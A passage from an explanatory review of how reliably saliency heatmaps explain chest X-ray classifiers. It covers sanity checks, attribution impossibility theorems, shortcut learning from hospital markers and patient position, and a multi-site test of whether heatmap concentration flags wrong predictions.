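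The result also depends on whether the test records the class score or the probability. If covering a lesion lowers the class score from 8 to 4, it removes half of the evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.98. Tests that record the probability can therefore miss large effects in images that the network classifies with high confidence.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing the randomization test is only weak evidence that a heatmap shows what the model uses. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and then colored a random cell would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did, but the map would explain nothing. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM passed the test on both their DenseNet and their vision transformer, even though its maps for the transformer agreed poorly with those of other methods.

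A failed sanity check isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains only one object, a method may highlight it even if the network has learned nothing, because there is little else to highlight. When the study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps for trained and random networks were clearly different. A method that fails on ordinary images can therefore depend on what the network learned. Chest X-rays resemble the one-object photographs in some ways, since the heart and lungs fill most of the frame.

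Repeatability is a different problem, because a network retrained from new random weights may reach the same accuracy using different evidence. For example, fluid around the lung can blunt the sharp angle between the ribs and the diaphragm and also whiten the lower chest. The two signs usually appear together, so one copy of the network could rely mostly on the angle and the other on the whitening. Faithful heatmaps of the two copies would then differ, and a method that gave both the same map would be wrong about at least one of them.

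*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No single ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete, meaning that it always places one of the two features ahead of the other. A computer has checked the proof. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires separately trained models to have the same explanation, although they consider some stability desirable.

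Retrained copies of a model may also differ in quality. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* compared five training runs on CheXpert that differed only in their initial weights. Both accuracy and the overlap between the heatmaps' peaks and the regions marked by experts varied substantially.

When two copies of a classifier produce different heatmaps, occlusion can help show whether the difference comes from the classifiers or the heatmap method. If covering the same regions affects the two copies' scores differently, the maps may correctly reflect differences between the classifiers. If it affects both scores in the same way, the heatmap method is probably at fault. Arun and colleagues' repeatability test compares only the maps, so it can't distinguish these cases.

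Even when heatmaps faithfully show what a classifier uses, they can change after retraining. A hospital that inspects one version's heatmaps and then installs a retrained version can't assume that the new version relies on the same signs.

### The impossibility theorems

Some researchers prefer SHAP and integrated gradients to simpler methods because they satisfy mathematical rules. Both are complete, meaning that the values they assign to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this image and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. Both are also linear, so if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the value it would get on its own.

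Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these rules don't guarantee a useful answer to questions such as whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. In their main theorem, someone sees only a feature's value and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the image, such as whether a small increase in the feature raises the output or leaves it unchanged. If the possible models include simple functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can represent, no method of choosing is reliably better than guessing for every such model.

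An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a marker letter, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Three models have these scores:

| Model | Score at brightness 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 1 | Value assigned to the letter | Effect of dimming the letter slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
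| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |

The scores follow straight lines between the listed points. Completeness depends only on the scores at the two ends, so it requires the letter's value to be 1 for all three models. That value therefore doesn't show how each model behaves near the actual image. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea in their proof for models with many features. They choose any behavior near the image and any value for the feature, then adjust the model far from the image until it has both.

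The theorem describes a worst case that training might rarely produce. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did no better on the three image datasets. But these tests changed one pixel at a time in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, so they are weak evidence about a heatmap that marks a whole region of a chest X-ray.

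The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which lacks the completeness property because its heatmap values don't add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Bilodeau and colleagues neither tested nor cited Grad-CAM. CAM comes closer because it is complete for the cells of the last feature maps. Before the ReLU, its average value is the class score minus the bias, which is the difference from the score when all the feature maps are zero.

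The theorem doesn't apply to CAM, because CAM explains only the network's last step, from the final feature maps to the score. That step is linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods describe linear models correctly. HiResCAM's guarantee for networks with a single fully connected layer also depends on this linearity. But CAM doesn't explain the more complicated part of the network, from the pixels to the final feature maps, so the pixels it marks may not be the ones that matter.

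Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. They calculate how many runs this takes if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. For a single feature, the chance of detecting an effect after *n* random changes is at least

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

where *ε* is the smallest effect of interest, *δ* is the largest change to the feature and *L* is the steepest possible slope. With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten watermark pixels that can change independently, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 runs.

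Treating the watermark as one object avoids most of that work. Alzubaidi and colleagues did this on shoulder X-rays when they erased the printed letters and ran the network again. This directly tests whether the letters affect the network's output, but it covers less than a heatmap, which is meant to show which parts of the whole image the network uses.

### Where the network looks, and how it combines what it finds

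Suppose a heatmap matched the occlusion results under several fills, changed with training and stayed similar across retrained copies of the network. It would then be good evidence that the marked regions affect the score for this image, that the effect depends on what the network learned and that training tends to produce it. The map still wouldn't show which feature in a region matters, or how the network combines regions.

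Suppose two networks detect fractures from a dark line in the bone and a step in the bone's outline. One adds up the evidence from the two signs, and the other responds only if both are present. Each reports a fracture if its score exceeds 0.5.

| Network | Both signs visible | Line covered | Step covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the signs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Requires both signs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

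Covering either the line or the step lowers the score by 1 in the first network and by 2 in the second. A perfectly faithful map would therefore give both signs equal heat in each network, and after rescaling, the two networks' maps would be identical. But the networks could still disagree on another patient. If a fine crack hasn't moved the bone, the X-ray shows a dark line but no step. The first network would give this image a score of 1 and detect the fracture, while the second would give it 0 and miss it.

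Covering the signs together as well as separately would distinguish the networks. In the first network, the separate drops add up to the joint drop of 2, while in the second they add up to 4. But few heatmap studies could test every combination. A 7 × 7 grid needs 49 runs to cover each cell alone and 1,176 to cover every pair, and it has more than 500 trillion combinations of covered cells.

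## Can a heatmap reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut?

Even if a heatmap doesn't show how a network combines regions, it could still show that the network uses a region unrelated to the disease. Researchers often use heatmaps to look for such shortcuts. Two well-known chest X-ray studies are the best evidence that this can work, although both also relied on other evidence.

### Hospitals, markers and shoulders

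In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a DenseNet-121 on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the NIH Clinical Center, the source of ChestX-ray14. Pneumonia was labeled on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

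The score of 0.931 was misleading even without the third hospital. The AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUROC compares, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH, so a network could rank them correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

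To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
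| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the networks did better on images from the two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain without a shortcut.

The study didn't need heatmaps to show any of this. Its class activation maps come from a different network, which the team trained to identify the hospital. That network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and some of its maps peaked on the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps suggested how a network could recognize the hospital, but they didn't show that the pneumonia network did so in the same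 way.

The calculation behind the maps also showed that the classifier could identify the hospital without the token. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. The maps of individual images don't show this, because the team subtracted each map's average to make the most influential spots stand out. A reader who saw only the bright token might wrongly conclude that covering it would remove the shortcut.

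In the second study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) made more use of heatmaps. They copied the way many groups had built COVID-19 classifiers, taking 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and the negative images from ChestX-ray14, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. A DenseNet-121 trained on this collection did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

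The external test revealed a problem, and the heatmaps suggested what it was. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares each image with many baseline images instead of one. Some maps marked the lungs, but many also marked side markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

They then tested two of these suspected shortcuts by editing images. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the class score for COVID-19 fell by 5.63 on the positive image and rose by 13.85 on the negative one. A rise of that size could take a predicted probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised the negative image's score as much.

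The second edit changed the patient's position. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to reach the top of the picture. When the team moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, the score rose by 6.57. The heatmap marked the shoulders only after the move, so nobody could have found this cue from the original image's heatmap.

They also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, and the classifiers usually labeled the altered images as the class they were made to resemble. The network changed markers and borders, but it also made the lungs clearer or hazier. This experiment therefore suggested more cues that the classifiers might use, while the swaps showed that particular cues affected the score.

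### Better maps without better performance

If heatmaps reliably revealed shortcuts, a network that stopped using one should produce a better map. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this by building shortcuts into the training data and reversing them in the test data.

The first experiment used artificial pictures containing one or two crosses. A small box in the left or right corner indicated the correct answer during training but the wrong answer during testing. A standard network learned to rely on the box, so its AUROC fell to about 0 in testing. Its heatmaps highlighted the box, so in this simple case they revealed the shortcut. Training methods that moved the heat away from the box also improved the AUROC.

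In a less reassuring control, the team trained another network on pictures with the pixels around the crosses shuffled, so that it could not learn the box. The network classified the test pictures well, yet its heatmap still marked the box.

On real X-rays, the link between the heatmaps and performance mostly disappeared. In one experiment, networks learned to detect pneumonia from training images in which 90% of the positives came from one view, either front-to-back or back-to-front. In the test images, 90% came from the other view. Viviano and colleagues tried five ways of making a network ignore everything outside the boxes radiologists had drawn around the pneumonia, and measured how well the heatmaps overlapped those boxes.

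| Training method | AUROC | IoU, plain gradient | IoU, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the box | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Make features similar for shuffled and whole images (ActDiff) | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Stop a second network from telling shuffled and whole images apart | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Penalize gradients outside the box (GradMask) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
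| Penalize gradients outside the box (Right for the Right Reasons) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The standard network did far worse than guessing because it had learned a rule that no longer held. ActDiff recovered most of the lost performance, although its heatmaps overlapped the pneumonia slightly less than the standard network's did. GradMask's heatmaps had the best overlap by either measure, but its network was no better than guessing, so anyone choosing between these networks by their heatmaps would have picked the wrong one.

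A similar experiment on enlarged hearts, with the hospital as the shortcut, gave mixed results. ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73 and the overlap, measured with the plain gradient, from 0.40 to 0.62. Shuffling gave the highest AUROC, 0.77, but didn't improve the overlap. These AUROC differences are about as large as the variation between copies of the same network.

The study is limited evidence against Grad-CAM because it didn't test that method. It also used small training sets and extreme correlations, and the networks could still have used misleading features inside the boxes. The maps did contain some information about the shortcut. Averaged over 500 images, the standard network's maps had more heat over the shoulders and abdomen than those of a network trained without the link between view and disease. A hospital that buys a classifier can't make this comparison because it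 has no copy trained without the shortcut.

### Looking for an unknown cue

DeGrave and colleagues knew that their data made shortcuts likely. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. As a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. The images were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

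They first measured how much each network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class that carried the cue in training. They classified a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue tested.

If a network relies only on the tag, the correct heatmap marks only the tag. The team used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare this ideal map with the output of four gradient methods. On hand X-rays, the methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, so they did mark a known, visible tag. But they still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images for the normal network, which ignored the tag. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied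 on it (0.71). Shared blank background may raise all of these scores, but heat on a tag is still weak evidence that the network uses it.

All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background. No map can mark the tag if none of the inspected images contains it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue to compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class that the cue might predict.

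They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier. Only some participants knew about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut, so lower is better. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes.

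| Explanation | Participants not told about shortcuts | Participants told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps made participants more cautious, but their ratings only moved from approval to the middle of the scale. Even participants who knew about the shortcuts didn't reject the classifier when they had heatmaps, only when they had TCAV, which requires someone to name the cue in advance.

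*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. It also evaluates explanations using models with and without a known shortcut, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a user with a single model would notice a shortcut.

### Visible and invisible shortcuts

Differences in where shortcuts produce heat could explain these results. A reader can spot a shortcut on a heatmap if the heat falls somewhere they would recognize as wrong. The cue usually has to be small, stay in one place and lie outside the anatomy, like the box beside the crosses or a metal token in the corner. A cue can be obvious on the X-ray and still not be recognizable from the heatmap.

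| Shortcut | Where the heat is likely to fall | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Side marker, caption or arrow | On the cue, outside the anatomy | Cover it or swap it with another image's |
| Exposure, sharpness or compression | Everywhere, or along bones and organ borders | Change it across the whole image |
| View or patient position | On the shoulders, heart or diaphragm | Score each view separately |
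| Chest drain in pneumothorax | On or beside the disease | Score patients without a drain separately |
| Patient's sex or age | On ordinary anatomy | Score each group separately |

Exposure is hard to see on a heatmap because it affects every cell. Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, with a 2 × 2 grid, a bias of zero and a threshold of 1. A hazy patch of lung adds 3 to one cell, and the look of a particular scanner adds 2 to all four.

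| Cell | From the disease | From the scanner | CAM | CAM rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The class score is (5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.75, of which 2 comes from the scanner and 0.75 from the disease. Without the scanner's contribution, the network would have missed the disease. A healthy patient on the same scanner would score 2 and get a false positive. But rescaling subtracts the lowest value from every cell, so the printed map shows a single hot spot exactly on the disease. Software that only divides by the highest value would leave the other cells at 0.4, a faint color that most readers would ignore.

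Real networks probably don't respond to sharpness so evenly. Blur is easiest to detect at edges, so the heatmap could highlight the ribs and the outline of the heart, which would look reassuring because it follows the anatomy.

Chest drains cause a different problem. Most of the pneumothorax images in one review of ChestX-ray14 showed a drain, which often runs through or next to the trapped air. One cell of a coarse heatmap can cover both, and the map would then score a hit in the pointing game whether the network detected the air or the drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a network that relies on the drain could miss a collapsed lung in the emergency department, where patients haven't yet received a drain.

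A more detailed heatmap might help reveal a shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compares Grad-CAM with gradient maps for correctly detected cases. Grad-CAM consistently marked the lower lungs and the border of the heart. The more detailed gradient maps also marked monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. However, gradient maps tend to trace sharp edges even in untrained networks, so these objects were possible shortcuts that still needed testing.

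### "Instead of dataset-specific confounders"

Some studies use heatmaps to argue that a classifier does not rely on shortcuts. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) combines five convolutional networks to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays, with an average AUROC of 0.932 on frontal images. It applies seven heatmap methods to images with confirmed findings and concludes that the predictions rest on anatomically relevant areas "instead of dataset-specific confounders".

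That conclusion needs much more evidence. Each printed map comes from a single network, but the final answer also depends on the other networks and on decision trees that combine their outputs. The figures show one positive case per finding, with no false positives for comparison. The study lists the lack of localization scores among its limitations.

Even perfect localization would make only visible shortcuts less likely. The frontal images mix front-to-back and back-to-front views, a difference that misled the pneumonia networks in Viviano and colleagues' experiment. The pneumothorax maps mark the edge of the lung, where there may be trapped air but also a drain.

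To support the claim, the researchers could cover side markers and captions, vary the exposure and blur, and record how the final output changes. These tests need only the output, so they would work on the whole ensemble, including the trees. Matching edits elsewhere in the image would serve as a control. The researchers could also report accuracy separately for each view, and for pneumothorax with and without drains. Finally, they could test the unchanged system at other hospitals. They already call for validation on outside collections such as PadChest. If the system passed, they could conclude that it doesn't depend much on the cues tested, but not that it has no dataset-specific confounders.

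Heatmaps can look reasonable even when the dataset is biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify the image. The heatmaps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but the difference between results on internal and external images still suggested bias in the data.

McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2025) make the same kind of claim about a CT model in *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, writing that Grad-CAM "confirmed" the model's focus on cancerous regions. They also tested the model on a dataset it had never trained on, which is much better evidence against source-specific shortcuts than the heatmaps are.

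### Changing the hospital, the cue or the patients

An external test can reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. But a fall in performance doesn't identify the cause, since the new hospital may also have different patients or labels. Performance can even rise, as it did for a DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues trained on NIH images. Its average AUROC for the same ten findings was 0.829 on NIH images and 0.893 on images from Hanoi, probably because the Hanoi labels were more accurate.

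Some shortcuts also work across hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the X-ray view at new hospitals, and that the difference in patient position existed in both of their collections. Shortcuts may therefore explain part of the performance that remained in their external test. Chest drains are another example, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax.

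A test set that reverses the link between the cue and the label is more revealing. The pneumonia network that had learned to use the X-ray view scored 0.20 on such a test, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Noisy labels or difficult patients would not easily explain a score that low.

Editing the image is the most direct way to test a suspected cue, because everything else stays the same. Such tests are most convincing when researchers add the cue to some images and remove it from others, use random patches as a control and report results for many images. Alzubaidi and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they erased letters from shoulder X-rays. Researchers could measure the letters' effect with the switching rate that Adebayo and colleagues used, which here would be the share of "normal" images that become "abnormal" when someone adds the letters.

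Convincingly removing a chest drain from an X-ray image is much harder than covering a letter, so a subgroup test is more practical. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with pneumothorax have a drain, and the classifier detects 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity is 84%, but its sensitivity for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, is 40%. A subgroup test also showed how much better a MURA classifier was at detecting metal than joint disease.

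Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023) made such comparisons on a larger scale in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*. They tested a trained classifier on 5,893 more recent patients and examined its performance by imaging technique, clinical factors and demographics. However, subgroup tests need a record of the cue for each patient, and small groups give imprecise results.

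Training a classifier not to use a suspected shortcut can also provide evidence. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its output doesn't depend on the view. It did better at an outside hospital than a standard classifier, which suggests that the standard one had relied on the view. Better data could prevent some of these problems. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, so that a classifier can't predict the diagnosis just by recognizing the hospital.

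Edits and subgroup tests both require someone to suspect the cue first. One way to find candidate cues is to train a network to predict the hospital, department or scanner from the image. If it succeeds, the image contains that information, but the disease classifier may not use it. Zech and colleagues did this for two parts of Mount Sinai, and their network correctly classified all 6,254 images as inpatient or emergency department. It could tell them apart because the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and the hospital stored their images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this by looking through the X-rays.

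## Can a heatmap show that a particular prediction is wrong?

Image edits and subgroup tests show how a classifier behaves over many X-rays, but a radiologist using it has one patient's prediction and no label to check it against. Many researchers treat the heatmap as that check and assume that when a prediction is wrong, the heatmap will highlight the wrong area. For example, *Enhancing Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification Using an Improved Ranking Loss* (2025) says of a misclassified X-ray that the model failed to identify the diseased areas "and, therefore, the prediction is incorrect."

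But a heatmap can also cover the right spot when the prediction is wrong. *A Curriculum Learning Strategy to Enhance the Accuracy of Classification* (2019) shows class activation maps that did this when the network mistook some nodules for consolidations and some consolidations for nodules. Single cases can't show which pattern is more common. The clinicians' review of *PulmoX-Net* heatmaps can't either, because it covered only correct predictions, and the maps for wrong predictions might have looked just as plausible.

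Chapagai and colleagues compared the two groups in November 2026, at the hospital where they had trained their classifiers and at two new sites.

### Anatomical enrichment

A new hospital has no radiologist's outlines to compare its heatmaps with, so the team needed a measure that software could calculate for any X-ray. They used a segmentation network to find the lungs and heart, drew a convex outline around them and widened it slightly to include the lowest corners of the lungs, where fluid collects. On average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased lay inside this outline. Anatomical enrichment is then

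*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If 60% of the heat falls in a chest region that covers 40% of the image, *E* is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1, and heat confined to the chest gives 1/0.4 = 2.5, the maximum for that image. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. On a tighter image where the chest covers 60%, the same 60% of the heat gives an *E* of 1.

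Enrichment is a lenient measure of plausibility because a map on the healthy left lung scores as well as one on the diseased right lung. It could reveal that a network relied on a marker in the corner of the image, but not that it relied on the wrong part of the chest.

### The test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ChestX-ray14. They tested both on 21,834 other images from that collection, 720 from CheXpert (Stanford) and 3,000 from VinDr-CXR (Hanoi). They counted each combination of image and finding as one decision, giving 303,768 per model.

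A model flags a finding as present when its score exceeds a threshold tuned on NIH images. False positives made up 64% of the DenseNet's flags at NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi, so there were many errors for a detection method to find.

The team wrote down three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong flags have less concentrated heatmaps than correct flags.
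3. Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

The third hypothesis sets the practical standard, because a classifier already gives a confidence score with every prediction. That score is also hard to improve on for detecting errors. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced ones consistently outperformed a simple baseline taken from the classifier's own output probabilities. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, likewise found that a baseline of this kind did best overall. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence by the decision margin and by how little the predicted probability changes when the image is mirrored.

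### Right and wrong flags look alike

The table shows how well the margin and the enrichment of the Grad-CAM map each separate correct flags from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. A value below 0.5 means wrong flags tended to score higher.

| Site | DenseNet, margin | DenseNet, enrichment | Transformer, margin | Transformer, enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
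| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

The margin is only a modest warning signal, but it beat enrichment in every case. Enrichment was clearly informative only for the DenseNet in Hanoi, where 57 of every 100 flags were wrong. Keeping the half of the flags with the largest margins reduced this to 42 per 100, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50. At NIH, the half with the highest enrichment had a slightly higher error rate than the full set.

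The second hypothesis mostly failed because a confident false positive needs strong evidence for the finding, just as a true positive does. For a network like this DenseNet, the class activation map only shows where the evidence already in the score is located. If an old scar at the base of the lung resembles fluid, both the evidence for "effusion" and the heat are in the chest. The DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1.

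Among flags, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin (0.15 at most), so it added information about the map that the margin didn't, but little about whether the flag was correct.

A stricter measure of location wouldn't catch every error either. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined 1,528 integrated gradients maps on VinDr-CXR, where radiologists had drawn boxes around the disease. In one group of false positives, the model gave a real abnormality the wrong name. The maps for these errors still put more of their heat inside the boxes than chance would predict, so a reader could find disease where the heat was even though the diagnosis was wrong.

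### A detector that got worse after the move

To test the third hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on half of the NIH test patients. It used the margin and the mirror-image signal, with or without enrichment, to predict whether a decision was correct. They then applied it unchanged to the other NIH patients and to both new sites, as a hospital might use a vendor's detector.

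Adding enrichment changed the DenseNet's AUROC for detecting wrong flags by +0.002 at NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. The transformer gained at most 0.005. The confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

The loss in Hanoi occurred even though enrichment was most informative there, because the detector transferred from NIH weighted it in the wrong direction. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight, −0.071. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right. Refitting the detector on Hanoi labels changed the weight to +0.348, but the gain was still only 0.009, with an interval that included zero.

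Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal. The Hanoi result is well supported, but the evidence from NIH is weaker because the interval for the AUROC of 0.484 runs from 0.468 to 0.502, which includes the chance level of 0.5. The change could therefore be from no relation to a positive one. Either change would cause much the same practical problem for a detector calibrated before deployment.

The mix of findings probably explains a good part of the change. Suppose the maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.9 and those for infiltration, a vague haze in the lung, always have 1.4, whether the flag is right or wrong. Two invented hospitals each have 100 flags of each kind:

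| Hospital | Correct enlarged-heart flags | Correct infiltration flags | AUROC of enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.4 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.6 |

Within each finding, enrichment does not help identify wrong predictions. When findings are combined, it seems to predict errors at one hospital and correct answers at the other, but only because it reflects which finding the model flagged.

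The real data partly fit this pattern. When the team scored each finding separately, the DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer than the pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. Enlarged hearts, which had the most concentrated maps of the findings compared, made up 3% of the DenseNet's flags at NIH but 15% in Hanoi.

The NIH and Hanoi datasets also differ in their labels and views. Some of the "false positives" at NIH are probably real findings that the radiologist left out of the report, and their maps would resemble those of true positives. The Hanoi images are all back-to-front views, while almost 40% of the NIH test images are front-to-back.

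### What changes in the maps at a new hospital

The evidence for the first hypothesis, that maps drift off the chest when a classifier moves to a new hospital, depends on the network. The DenseNet's enrichment barely changed over all flags, but within individual findings its maps became less concentrated for five of six at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. Median enrichment for enlarged hearts fell from 1.94 at NIH to 1.71 at Stanford. The transformer's maps became less concentrated for four findings in Hanoi and more concentrated for two.

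A hospital could measure such shifts without labels and might learn from them that its images differ from the training data, but not whether the classifier has become less reliable. The DenseNet ranked patients better in Hanoi than at NIH, even though several of its maps were less concentrated in Hanoi.

The opposite combination also occurs. Chapagai and colleagues cite *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which Mamun and colleagues found that the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable on outside data while calibration got worse. (If a model is well calibrated, findings given a probability of 80%, for example, are present 80% of the time.) Someone who monitored only the maps would have missed the decline in calibration.

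### Missed findings

The result was different when the model did not flag a finding. In these cases, an error is a missed disease. The DenseNet's missed findings had more concentrated maps than its correct negatives, the opposite of what a reader might expect. The AUROC of enrichment was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Treating high enrichment as a warning of a missed finding instead gives 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

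These are mostly near misses. When the network detects a small effusion too weakly to cross the threshold, the positive evidence is still concentrated in the chest, whereas when there is no effusion, any faint positive evidence can be anywhere in the image. The margin already captures most of this, since a near miss is by definition close to the threshold. The margin scored 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842 at the three sites.

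With the detector fitted at NIH, enrichment again added almost nothing. Refitting it with local labels helped somewhat more, raising the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the DenseNet in Hanoi. This is the best result for heatmaps in the study. But refitting requires labeled cases from the new hospital, and Chapagai and colleagues think those cases are better used to re-tune the thresholds and confidence scores. That seems right for edema at Stanford, where the DenseNet missed nearly every case with the old threshold.

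Zain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted missed findings into "attentive" ones, where the map still marked the disease, and "blind" ones, where it did not. For one of their three networks, a transformer called Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. A map can therefore mark a disease that the network reports as absent, so readers can't take a correctly placed mark as confirmation of the prediction.

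### Could another map or measure do better?

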